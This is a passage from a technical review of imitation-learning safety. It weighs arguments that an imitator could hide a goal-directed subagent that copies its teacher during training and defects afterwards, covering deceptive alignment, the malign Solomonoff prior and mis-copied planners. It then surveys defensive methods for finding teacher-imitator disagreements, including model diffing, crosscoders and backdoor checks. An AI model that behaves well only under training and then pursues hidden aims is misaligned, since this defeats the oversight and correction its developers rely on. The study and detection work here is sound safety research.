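Candidate B is dangerous by accident, since nothing in it chooses the power cut as a good moment to open the vault. Some alignment researchers worry about a worse case, in which the imitator contains a process with its own aims. Such a process could match the teacher while that served its aims, then depart from the teacher's policy when doing so served them better.

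Cohen and Hutter consider it unlikely that an imitator would take control of humanity and then let it die out, because that would be a terrible imitation of a human. No human has ever had such control, and very few would accept extinction if they had it. Training pushes the imitator to be indistinguishable from a human, so they want anyone who predicts such a failure to justify every step leading to it.

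Their first observation is weaker than it looks, because no human has ever been able to take such control. The record therefore doesn't show what people would do with that ability, and an imitator that gained it would be in an unfamiliar situation. The argument is stronger for an imitator whose abilities stay at a human level. *Conditioning Predictive Models* finds no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the abilities of the people it copies, which gives some support for that limit. But developers could get around the limit by asking a predictive model what more capable future humans would write.

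#### Copying a planner slightly wrong

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, starts from the fact that people plan:

1. A flexible model that favours simple explanations and trains on human decisions should learn a good approximation of the process behind them, which includes planning.
2. It will probably not learn exactly the right process.
3. It might therefore plan towards aims that people don't share. Such a planner is likely to seek things that are useful for many aims, which could make it dangerous.

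In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited time ahead, and the imitator learns the same planning process without the limit. If every task in the record takes a week, a planner that looks a month ahead and one that looks ahead indefinitely may choose identical actions. The version without a limit may also be the shorter program. Krueger was unsure how much the problem matters and noted that small mistakes in copying might be harmless.

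Cohen and Hutter restate the argument as a claim that "achieve X optimally" is a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would", and that the imitator will adopt the simpler one. They reply that a predictor has to explain all its data. An optimal planner would predict human behaviour very badly, because it would take over the world before doing an ordinary task and people don't. A model that acted like a human in most situations and optimally in a few would need extra instructions specifying when to switch. They expect an advanced learning algorithm to correct a slightly wrong planner if a small change is enough to do so.

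This is a good answer for an imitator trained on a wide range of human behaviour. It is less convincing for narrow data, such as a record of week-long tasks, where the wrong planner makes no errors for training to correct. Real training can also miss an available improvement, as it did with Stanton and colleagues' image networks, though those networks were small and their errors did not involve planning.

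Experiments support the second premise, since imitators rarely copy their teachers exactly. The experimental evidence on the first premise is mixed. The chess transformers learned to choose many of Stockfish's moves without learning to search as deeply as Stockfish does, so a good imitator of a planner doesn't have to plan in the same way. The third premise remains untested. None of the failures in the earlier sections came from an imitator that planned towards aims its teacher lacked.

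#### Agents inside a predictor

Christiano's argument, which dates from 2016, concerns Solomonoff induction. He restated it in 2021 in the discussion of Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Solomonoff induction gives the most weight to the shortest programs that reproduce the data.
2. Some very short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings could evolve in them.
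3. Those beings might work out that someone outside could be using such programs to make predictions, and might want to influence the decisions that depend on them.
4. They could do so by controlling whichever part of their universe serves as the program's output. They would reproduce the outside data until an important prediction came up, then get it wrong on purpose.
5. An honest program for our universe must also specify where in it to find the data, such as the recordings of one particular camera. Christiano thinks this takes more bits than specifying an output that intelligent beings have deliberately made easy to find.
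6. The beings' programs could therefore have more weight than the honest one.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrates the second step with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules. The program must specify which universe to simulate and how to read its output, for example by sampling one cell at regular intervals. It needs no separate description of the beings, because they arise from the rules.

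Cohen's main objection is to the fourth step. The beings can't see which part of their universe serves as the output, and intelligence doesn't help them work it out if they have no evidence to reason from. In his example, the program has 80 instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing. That gives 3⁸⁰ possibilities, so a blind guess would reduce the weight by about 127 bits.

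Christiano replied that the beings can ignore outputs beyond their control and try to influence many of the others at once, for example by building vast numbers of cameras or running experiments at unprecedented energies. He also argued that acting on the plan with only 1% probability would carry a penalty of about 7 bits and leave the other 99% of their histories free for other aims. Cohen doubted that sensible beings would choose at random whether to act on it, or would put effort into a plan without any sign of whether it was working.

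Cohen and Hutter later added an objection that doesn't depend on the beings' psychology. The beings must choose which data to reproduce, so they need some way to pick out important worlds at random. A program could pick a world in the same way without including the beings, and Cohen and Hutter think this program would be shorter. If it were not, they argue, we should conclude that such beings are producing our observations.

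According to a later discussion, *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the argument works only if understanding a predictor well enough to manipulate it takes less computation than running it. One participant doubted that such a gap exists. Another thought gaps like this were common, because different algorithms for the same problem vary greatly in efficiency.

Nobody can test this argument directly, because no computer can run Solomonoff induction. Even if every premise is true of the ideal predictor, we would need a further argument to show that a trained network contains anything similar. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano himself thinks only that the argument might be correct for the advanced AI systems people will build.

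#### Deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper on learned optimisation suggested that a network might behave well in training in order to avoid being changed. Cohen and Hutter set out how the argument would apply to an imitator:

1. Developers train a neural network to imitate a human.
2. Training may produce a network containing a subagent, a process with a goal of its own that controls the network's output.
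3. The subagent understands that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs in training determine how its weights will change, and that its outputs after training will affect the world.
4. It therefore imitates the human throughout training, to protect its weights and its goal.
5. After training, it pursues that goal.
6. Training can't favour an honest network over this one, because both fit the record equally well.

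Cohen and Hutter note that the original paper's examples involved reinforcement learning, and that it presented such deception only as a possibility. They also dispute the third premise, arguing that a subagent inside an imitator exists only because it helps make predictions. To do that, it needs to model the computation up to the next prediction, but it doesn't need to model any later effects of its choices. It has never observed such effects, so including them would complicate its world model unnecessarily.

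An imitator of human writing could learn how AI training works from its data, which seems to make the third premise easier to satisfy. Cohen and Hutter accept that the subagent may know a great deal about Earth, but they argue that knowing about a computer on Earth is different from having a model in which one's own choices change what that computer does.

They also doubt that the subagent could protect itself, as the fourth premise requires. Some part of the network must work out what the human would do, and in training the subagent's only useful function is to approve the result. A constant "yes" would work just as well, so nothing in training would preserve the rest of the subagent, and its weights may be reused. Cohen and Hutter compare it to a network that can recognise both pictures and music, whose ability to recognise music will fade if training continues with pictures alone. They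 don't consider this argument conclusive, particularly for networks that use the same weights for several purposes.

Lee and colleagues found that the suppressed abilities they studied usually survived unlearning, which suggests that an idle subagent would not fade quickly. But unlearning is short compared with the training that builds a network, so this does not show how long one would last.

Experiments with backdoored teachers show that a network can hide a departure, but developers deliberately trained that departure into the teachers, and it required no goal or reasoning about training. The experiments do not test whether imitation alone produces a subagent with the beliefs in the third premise, or whether that subagent could keep its weights from changing.

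### The price of guarding against treacherous candidates

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's remedy could work even if all three arguments are right. As long as the true policy is a leading candidate, a treacherous candidate can make the imitator ask more questions, but can't make it do anything the teacher would never do.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed a rule that requires fewer queries in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. It covers the case of two possible actions and candidates that predict one of them with certainty. Suppose that treacherous candidates started with a total weight of at most ε, and the true policy with at least δ. For each action, the imitator adds up the starting weights of the candidates that predict it and have made no mistakes so far. If one total exceeds the other by more than ε, the treacherous candidates can't have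 changed which is larger, so the imitator acts without querying the demonstrator. With ε at 0.05, it would act on totals of 0.6 and 0.3 but query on totals of 0.32 and 0.30. It also acts without querying if all the remaining candidates predict the same action.

The number of questions is then roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. Christiano agreed that this solves the problem for a teacher who never acts at random, but expected the second term to become (ε/δ)² for a teacher who sometimes does. He thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the method useless. Kosoy was more optimistic, because a poor choice of starting weights would often affect the true policy and the treacherous candidates in similar ways.

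Christiano also pointed out that noticing disagreements between candidates would take more computing power. Training a neural network is more like finding the single best candidate than keeping a weighted list, and efficient systems will probably run one candidate most of the time. To notice a disagreement, a system would have to run enough candidates to include the true one, which he estimated would multiply the computation for each decision by about the same ratio, ε/δ.

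## How to search for disagreements between two models

Christiano's point about the difficulty of noticing disagreements also applies to real models. A developer who has a teacher and a finished imitator can compare them on any input, but can't try every input. The simplest search draws inputs at random, and more elaborate searches choose inputs where the two models are likely to differ or where a difference would matter.

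### Random sampling and its limit

Suppose two models behave differently on a fraction p of inputs. A random sample of n inputs misses every disagreement with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives

n ≈ ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

A developer needs about 3,000 random samples to have a 95% chance of finding a disagreement that occurs on one input in a thousand, and about three million for one that occurs on one input in a million. If 3,000 samples turn up no disagreement, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. With a million user requests a day, the imitator could still depart from the policy up to a thousand times a day.

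The formula assumes that one pair of answers to an input is enough to reveal the disagreement. If the imitator departs from its teacher only 30% of the time on the affected inputs, the number of inputs needed rises to 10/p. Nobody can read three million pairs of answers, so the developer also needs an automatic test for disagreement.

The fraction p also depends on where the inputs come from. If a backdoor's trigger phrase never occurs in the source, p is zero and no sample from it, however large, will reveal the backdoor. In the one-in-a-million case, a developer who can guess which kind of input matters and draw it a thousand times as often needs only 3,000 samples instead of three million, but guessing well requires some idea of what the departure is.

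### Running on from each disagreement

Random sampling gives a trivial disagreement as much weight as a disastrous one. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) introduces an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS that ranks disagreements. It works on policies that act in a simulator and always take the action with the highest Q-value, the policy's estimate of the future reward from that action. The algorithm is meant to show a person how two finished policies differ, whereas De Haan and colleagues looked for disagreements to choose among candidate policies.

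1. One policy, the Leader, acts. In every state, the program asks the other policy, the Disagreer, what it would do.
2. If the two choose different actions, the program records the state. It lets the Disagreer act from there for a fixed number of steps (five in the game Frogger, ten in a highway simulator) and records where it goes.
3. The program returns the simulator to the recorded state, and the Leader carries on until the next disagreement. This continues for ten episodes.
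4. The policies swap roles, and the program repeats the whole process.
5. For each disagreement, the program compares the states that the two policies reached after the same number of steps. It rescales each policy's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, then values a state by adding the two policies' highest Q-values there. The importance of the disagreement is the difference between the values of the two final states.
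6. The program makes video clips of the five most important disagreements, leaving out any that overlap too much.

Suppose the Leader's car ends up in a state that the two policies value at 0.9 and 0.8, and the Disagreer's car in one that they value at 0.3 and 0.4. The importance is (0.9 + 0.8) − (0.3 + 0.4) = 1. If the cars instead overtake a lorry on different sides and end up in nearly the same place, the importance is close to zero, even if each policy assigned a lower value to the other's first move than to its own.

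Each policy must take a turn as Leader because the Leader determines which situations the search covers. A search led only by the teacher would never reach the dead ends that an imitator gets into. If the imitator always led, the search might miss situations that only the more skilful teacher reaches, such as the later stages of a game.

The ranking can miss disagreements that reflect different preferences. If each policy values its own final state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.2, both states have a total value of 1.1, so the disagreement gets an importance of zero. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues look for such disagreements in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021). They collect disagreements in the same way, then keep those where both policies are confident in their choice, value the starting state about equally, and give similar values to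 the outcomes they each reach. For example, one driving policy might merge behind another car while a second speeds up to merge in front of it. If one policy values its own outcome much less than the other values its own, the researchers attribute the disagreement to a difference in ability. For an imitator, this could help distinguish a clumsy copy from one that has learned different priorities.

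An imitator trained by behavioural cloning has no Q-values, so a developer would have to rank its disagreements by the teacher's Q-values alone or by a measured outcome, such as collisions.

#### The user studies

Amitai and Amir tested whether the clips help people compare policies. They showed pairs of Frogger players to 74 people and asked which player was better. The three players had average scores of about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. Some participants saw clips from DISAGREEMENTS, and the rest saw clips from HIGHLIGHTS, an older method that selects each player's most important moments separately. The DISAGREEMENTS group was significantly more successful at identifying the better player in all three pairs. Some people in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best player was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs.

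The second study's results were less clear. It asked 45 people which of two driving policies put more weight on, for example, speed or keeping its distance. DISAGREEMENTS had a significant advantage on one pair, but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. On one question about another pair, DISAGREEMENTS did somewhat worse, though not significantly. Participants had no clear preference between the methods.

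The policies always take their top choice, so every recorded disagreement is real, and the only possible false alarm is a disagreement that doesn't matter. The studies measured how well people understood the clips, but not how many important disagreements the search missed.

### Describing differences between paired answers

A language model's sampled answers vary, so a search for any difference between two models would flag almost every prompt. Researchers therefore look for differences that recur, a practice they call model diffing.

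In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had two models answer the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. A third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, listed the differences between each pair of answers. A program grouped similar differences, and Gemini summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "uses tables more often". The researchers discarded any group in which fewer than 65% of the differences pointed to the same model.

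They tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For each pair of answers, a judge (again Gemini) decided which one showed the behaviour more strongly, if either did, without knowing which model the hypothesis named. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge detected the behaviour. Its accuracy is the share of those cases in which the judge picked the predicted model, so guessing would give 50%.

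In the first test, the researchers compared a Qwen model with a version trained to give risky financial advice. The method found that the trained version gave "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice, with an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. It also found that the trained version's answers were much shorter. The researchers confirmed this by counting an average of 68 tokens per answer, compared with 496 for the original model.

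The second test failed. The researchers used a Gemma model trained to assume that the user was a woman, but the method found only side effects of the training, such as shorter answers and invented facts. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing the assumption. The researchers collected 200 answers from each model to each of these 57 prompts, and both models assumed a female user in less than 7% of their answers, with no significant difference between them. The judge was also inconsistent, classing one travel article containing the words "especially for women" as assuming a female reader and another with the same words as neutral.

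The hypotheses were less reliable when the differences were subtle. Average accuracy was above 87% in the first two tests, but only 63% when Kempf and colleagues compared two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Some of those hypotheses were still correct, such as the one that the newer release used tables more often. It used them in 13.9% of answers, compared with 0.7% for the older release.

A method that groups recurring differences needs several examples of each, so it needs more samples than the 3/p rule gives. A departure that occurs on one prompt in a thousand would appear about once in this dataset, too rarely to form a group.

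#### Controlling false alarms

If a language model proposes 135 differences and the developer tests each at the usual 5% level, about seven will pass by chance even if none is real. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) use a standard correction that aims to keep false findings to 5% of those that pass. To test each proposed difference, a separate model scores how well new answers fit its description, without being told which model wrote them. The difference passes only if the scores separate the two models well enough.

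The researchers first created differences by instructing a model to adopt one of 36 personas. The method recovered the persona in every run, even though all its prompts were about other subjects. This test was fairly easy because an instructed persona affects most answers.

They also compared a Llama model with a version trained to unlearn the Harry Potter books. On prompts about values and personality, none of the 135 hypotheses passed, which suggests that the method doesn't produce false differences when there is little to find. But on prompts to complete sentences from Wikipedia, about 10 of 50 passed, and the altered model often gave vaguer or wrong completions. The results of a search therefore depend heavily on its prompts.

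In another case, the researchers edited a model's weights to change ten facts, including one whose answer was Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model began bringing up Albanian and Soviet politics when asked about entertainers, which no ordinary benchmark would have tested for.

The method also found large differences between a Llama model before and after distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with 108 of 135 hypotheses passing. This comparison shows what distillation changed. To find where the imitator departs from its teacher, a developer could run the same test with DeepSeek-R1's answers in place of the original Llama's. Running it on two sets of DeepSeek-R1's own answers would give a direct estimate of the false alarms.

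A description can pass the test even if parts of it are false. Descriptions tend to combine several differences, and only one of them may have allowed the scoring model to tell the answers apart.

### Finding kinds of text that one model predicts better

As in the backdoor experiments, a model's probabilities can reveal differences that its sampled text doesn't show. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) used these probabilities to find kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. For each word in a collection of about 80 million, they combined a numerical summary of the word and its context with the probabilities that the two models gave it. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each combination using a few of 3,000 features. A feature might correspond to "were" in phrases like "if you were", or to exclamation marks after emotional statements.

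The researchers kept a feature only if the two models' probabilities differed substantially on the words that activated it most. A language model labelled each group of words, checked its own label and rejected groups that made no sense. The researchers corrected or discarded the remaining bad labels by hand.

Many of these differences did not show up in averages. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size predicted the text as a whole almost equally well, yet comparing them produced more features than any other comparison. The Llama models were better at predicting tabs and quotation marks, and the OLMo models were better at predicting commas and semicolons. The chat version of a Llama model was worse overall than the original but better on 17 of the 26 features that separated them, many of them stylistic features of stories.

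To test whether the features also predict what models write, Tjuatja and Neubig chose eight strings that one model should produce more often than the other and counted them in 500 texts from each. Six predictions held. One did not reach significance, and one string, the "morrow" in "to-morrow", never appeared in those texts. In 5,000 texts, it appeared 20 times from the model expected to use it more and never from the other.

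Large gaps in probability are not always interesting. Kempf and colleagues also searched for the individual tokens on which two models disagreed most, and found mainly formatting habits, such as using single or double dollar signs around equations. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports more promising results from small shifts in token scores, which can reveal the purpose of a model's further training even in text unrelated to it.

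### Comparing the models' internal features

A crosscoder is a separate network that compares the internal activity of two models as they process the same text. It learns a shared dictionary of features and reconstructs both models' activity from a few of them at a time. Each feature has one vector for the first model's activity and another for the second's. If one of these vectors has almost zero length, the feature seems to belong only to the other model.

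When a crosscoder feature seems to exist in only one model, the other model often represents the same concept. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, examined 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Most were not unique to it, and had been misclassified for two reasons. The standard training method penalises the length of each direction, so if a feature is weaker in one model, training can shrink its direction there to zero. The crosscoder may also represent the same concept with one feature in the chat model and a combination of others in the original model.

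The researchers detected the false alarms by measuring how much each "chat-only" feature helped to reconstruct the original model's activity. A feature that exists only in the chat model should hardly help. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the most active features instead of using the length penalty. Most of its chat-only features passed the test.

To see whether these features affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added them to the original model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Adding the half of the features that seemed most exclusive removed 50% of the KL divergence from the chat model over the early tokens of an answer, while adding the other half removed 6%. With the standard crosscoder, the same ranking did not predict which features would reduce the divergence most.

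Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended the method to models with different designs. They reserve part of the dictionary for each model, so that training does not push those features to be shared. In an artificial test with known answers, this change found more of the concepts exclusive to one model but generally raised more false alarms. They consider the extra false alarms worth accepting in safety work, because someone can check them later.

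Researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B and found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Strengthening it made Qwen's answers about Tiananmen Square resemble propaganda, and weakening it made them more truthful. In another comparison, they found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds, a difference they had not expected.

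Most of the features that seemed exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Results also varied between training runs. The feature for the Communist Party's positions appeared in all three runs, but a Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend crosscoders as a first screening step. In early experiments, their version worked poorly for comparing a model with a further-trained copy of itself, which could be a problem for imitators that start from their teacher's weights.

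According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, further training can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and current methods can't distinguish this rotation from a new feature. Two models can therefore differ internally and still behave identically, so a developer has to check whether an internal difference changes the models' answers.

### Access to the models

| Method | Needed from both models | Also needed |
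|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Answers | An automatic test for disagreement |
| DISAGREEMENTS | Actions, and Q-values for the ranking | A simulator that can return to an earlier state |
| Descriptions of paired answers | Answers | Language models to describe and judge the differences |
| Text features | Probabilities of given tokens | A large collection of text |
| Crosscoders | Weights, to record internal activity | Up to 100 million matched tokens in Jiralerspong and Bricken's work |

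Developers usually have their imitator's weights but may be able to reach the teacher only through a commercial service that returns text. In that case they can use only random sampling and descriptions of paired answers. Starting with these methods makes sense even with full access, because they measure behaviour directly and are cheap. Pope and colleagues spent about nine cents per hypothesis.

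### Analysing a single disagreement

Suppose a search finds a request of about 1,000 words that the teacher answered and the imitator refused. The developer should first rerun the request on both models to check whether the difference was due to chance. In 20 runs of each model, the imitator might refuse nine times and the teacher once. If those ten refusals had fallen at random among the 40 runs, the teacher would have had one or none only about 0.4% of the time.

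That would be good evidence if the developer had chosen the request in advance. But if the developer had tested 10,000 similar requests this way, about 40 would show such a split by chance. The developer therefore needs to test the request again, using only new runs.

Always choosing the most probable token removes the randomness of sampling, but the two models can still disagree for accidental reasons, such as a difference in numerical precision. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) searches for inputs on which copies of one model that differ only in precision produce different outputs. The teacher and imitator should therefore run at the same precision and, if possible, on the same software.

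Next, the developer shortens the input while preserving the difference between the models. The developer deletes part of the request, runs both models several times, and keeps the deletion if the gap in refusals is still there. If a single short phrase causes the refusal, cutting the request in half each time would isolate it in about ten rounds. If the cause is a combination of phrases, neither half will trigger the refusal alone, and the developer has to remove smaller pieces one at a time. The imitator may also start refusing for a new reason, so the developer should read the answers as well as count the refusals.

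A short input makes the cause easier to test. The developer can insert the remaining phrase into unrelated requests and compare it with other phrases of the same length, as Sumit and colleagues did with their triggers. For an agent in a simulator, the developer can similarly shorten the episode by starting from later and later states until the policies no longer disagree.

Finally, the developer can train a second imitator on the same data. It must start from different weights, because language models distilled from identical weights on identical answers were almost indistinguishable in earlier experiments. If the second imitator answers the request normally, the refusal was probably an accident of the first training run. If it also refuses, the cause is more likely to be in the data, the training method or the network's design. The developer can also train an imitator of an independent teacher,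 the control that Stanton and colleagues used, to check whether the refusal is related to this teacher.

A second imitator can't by itself reveal the cause of a departure. Any network trained on ChessBench's single positions would be unable to predict a draw by repetition, because it doesn't receive the earlier moves. To confirm that this is the cause, a developer would have to train a network that does receive them.
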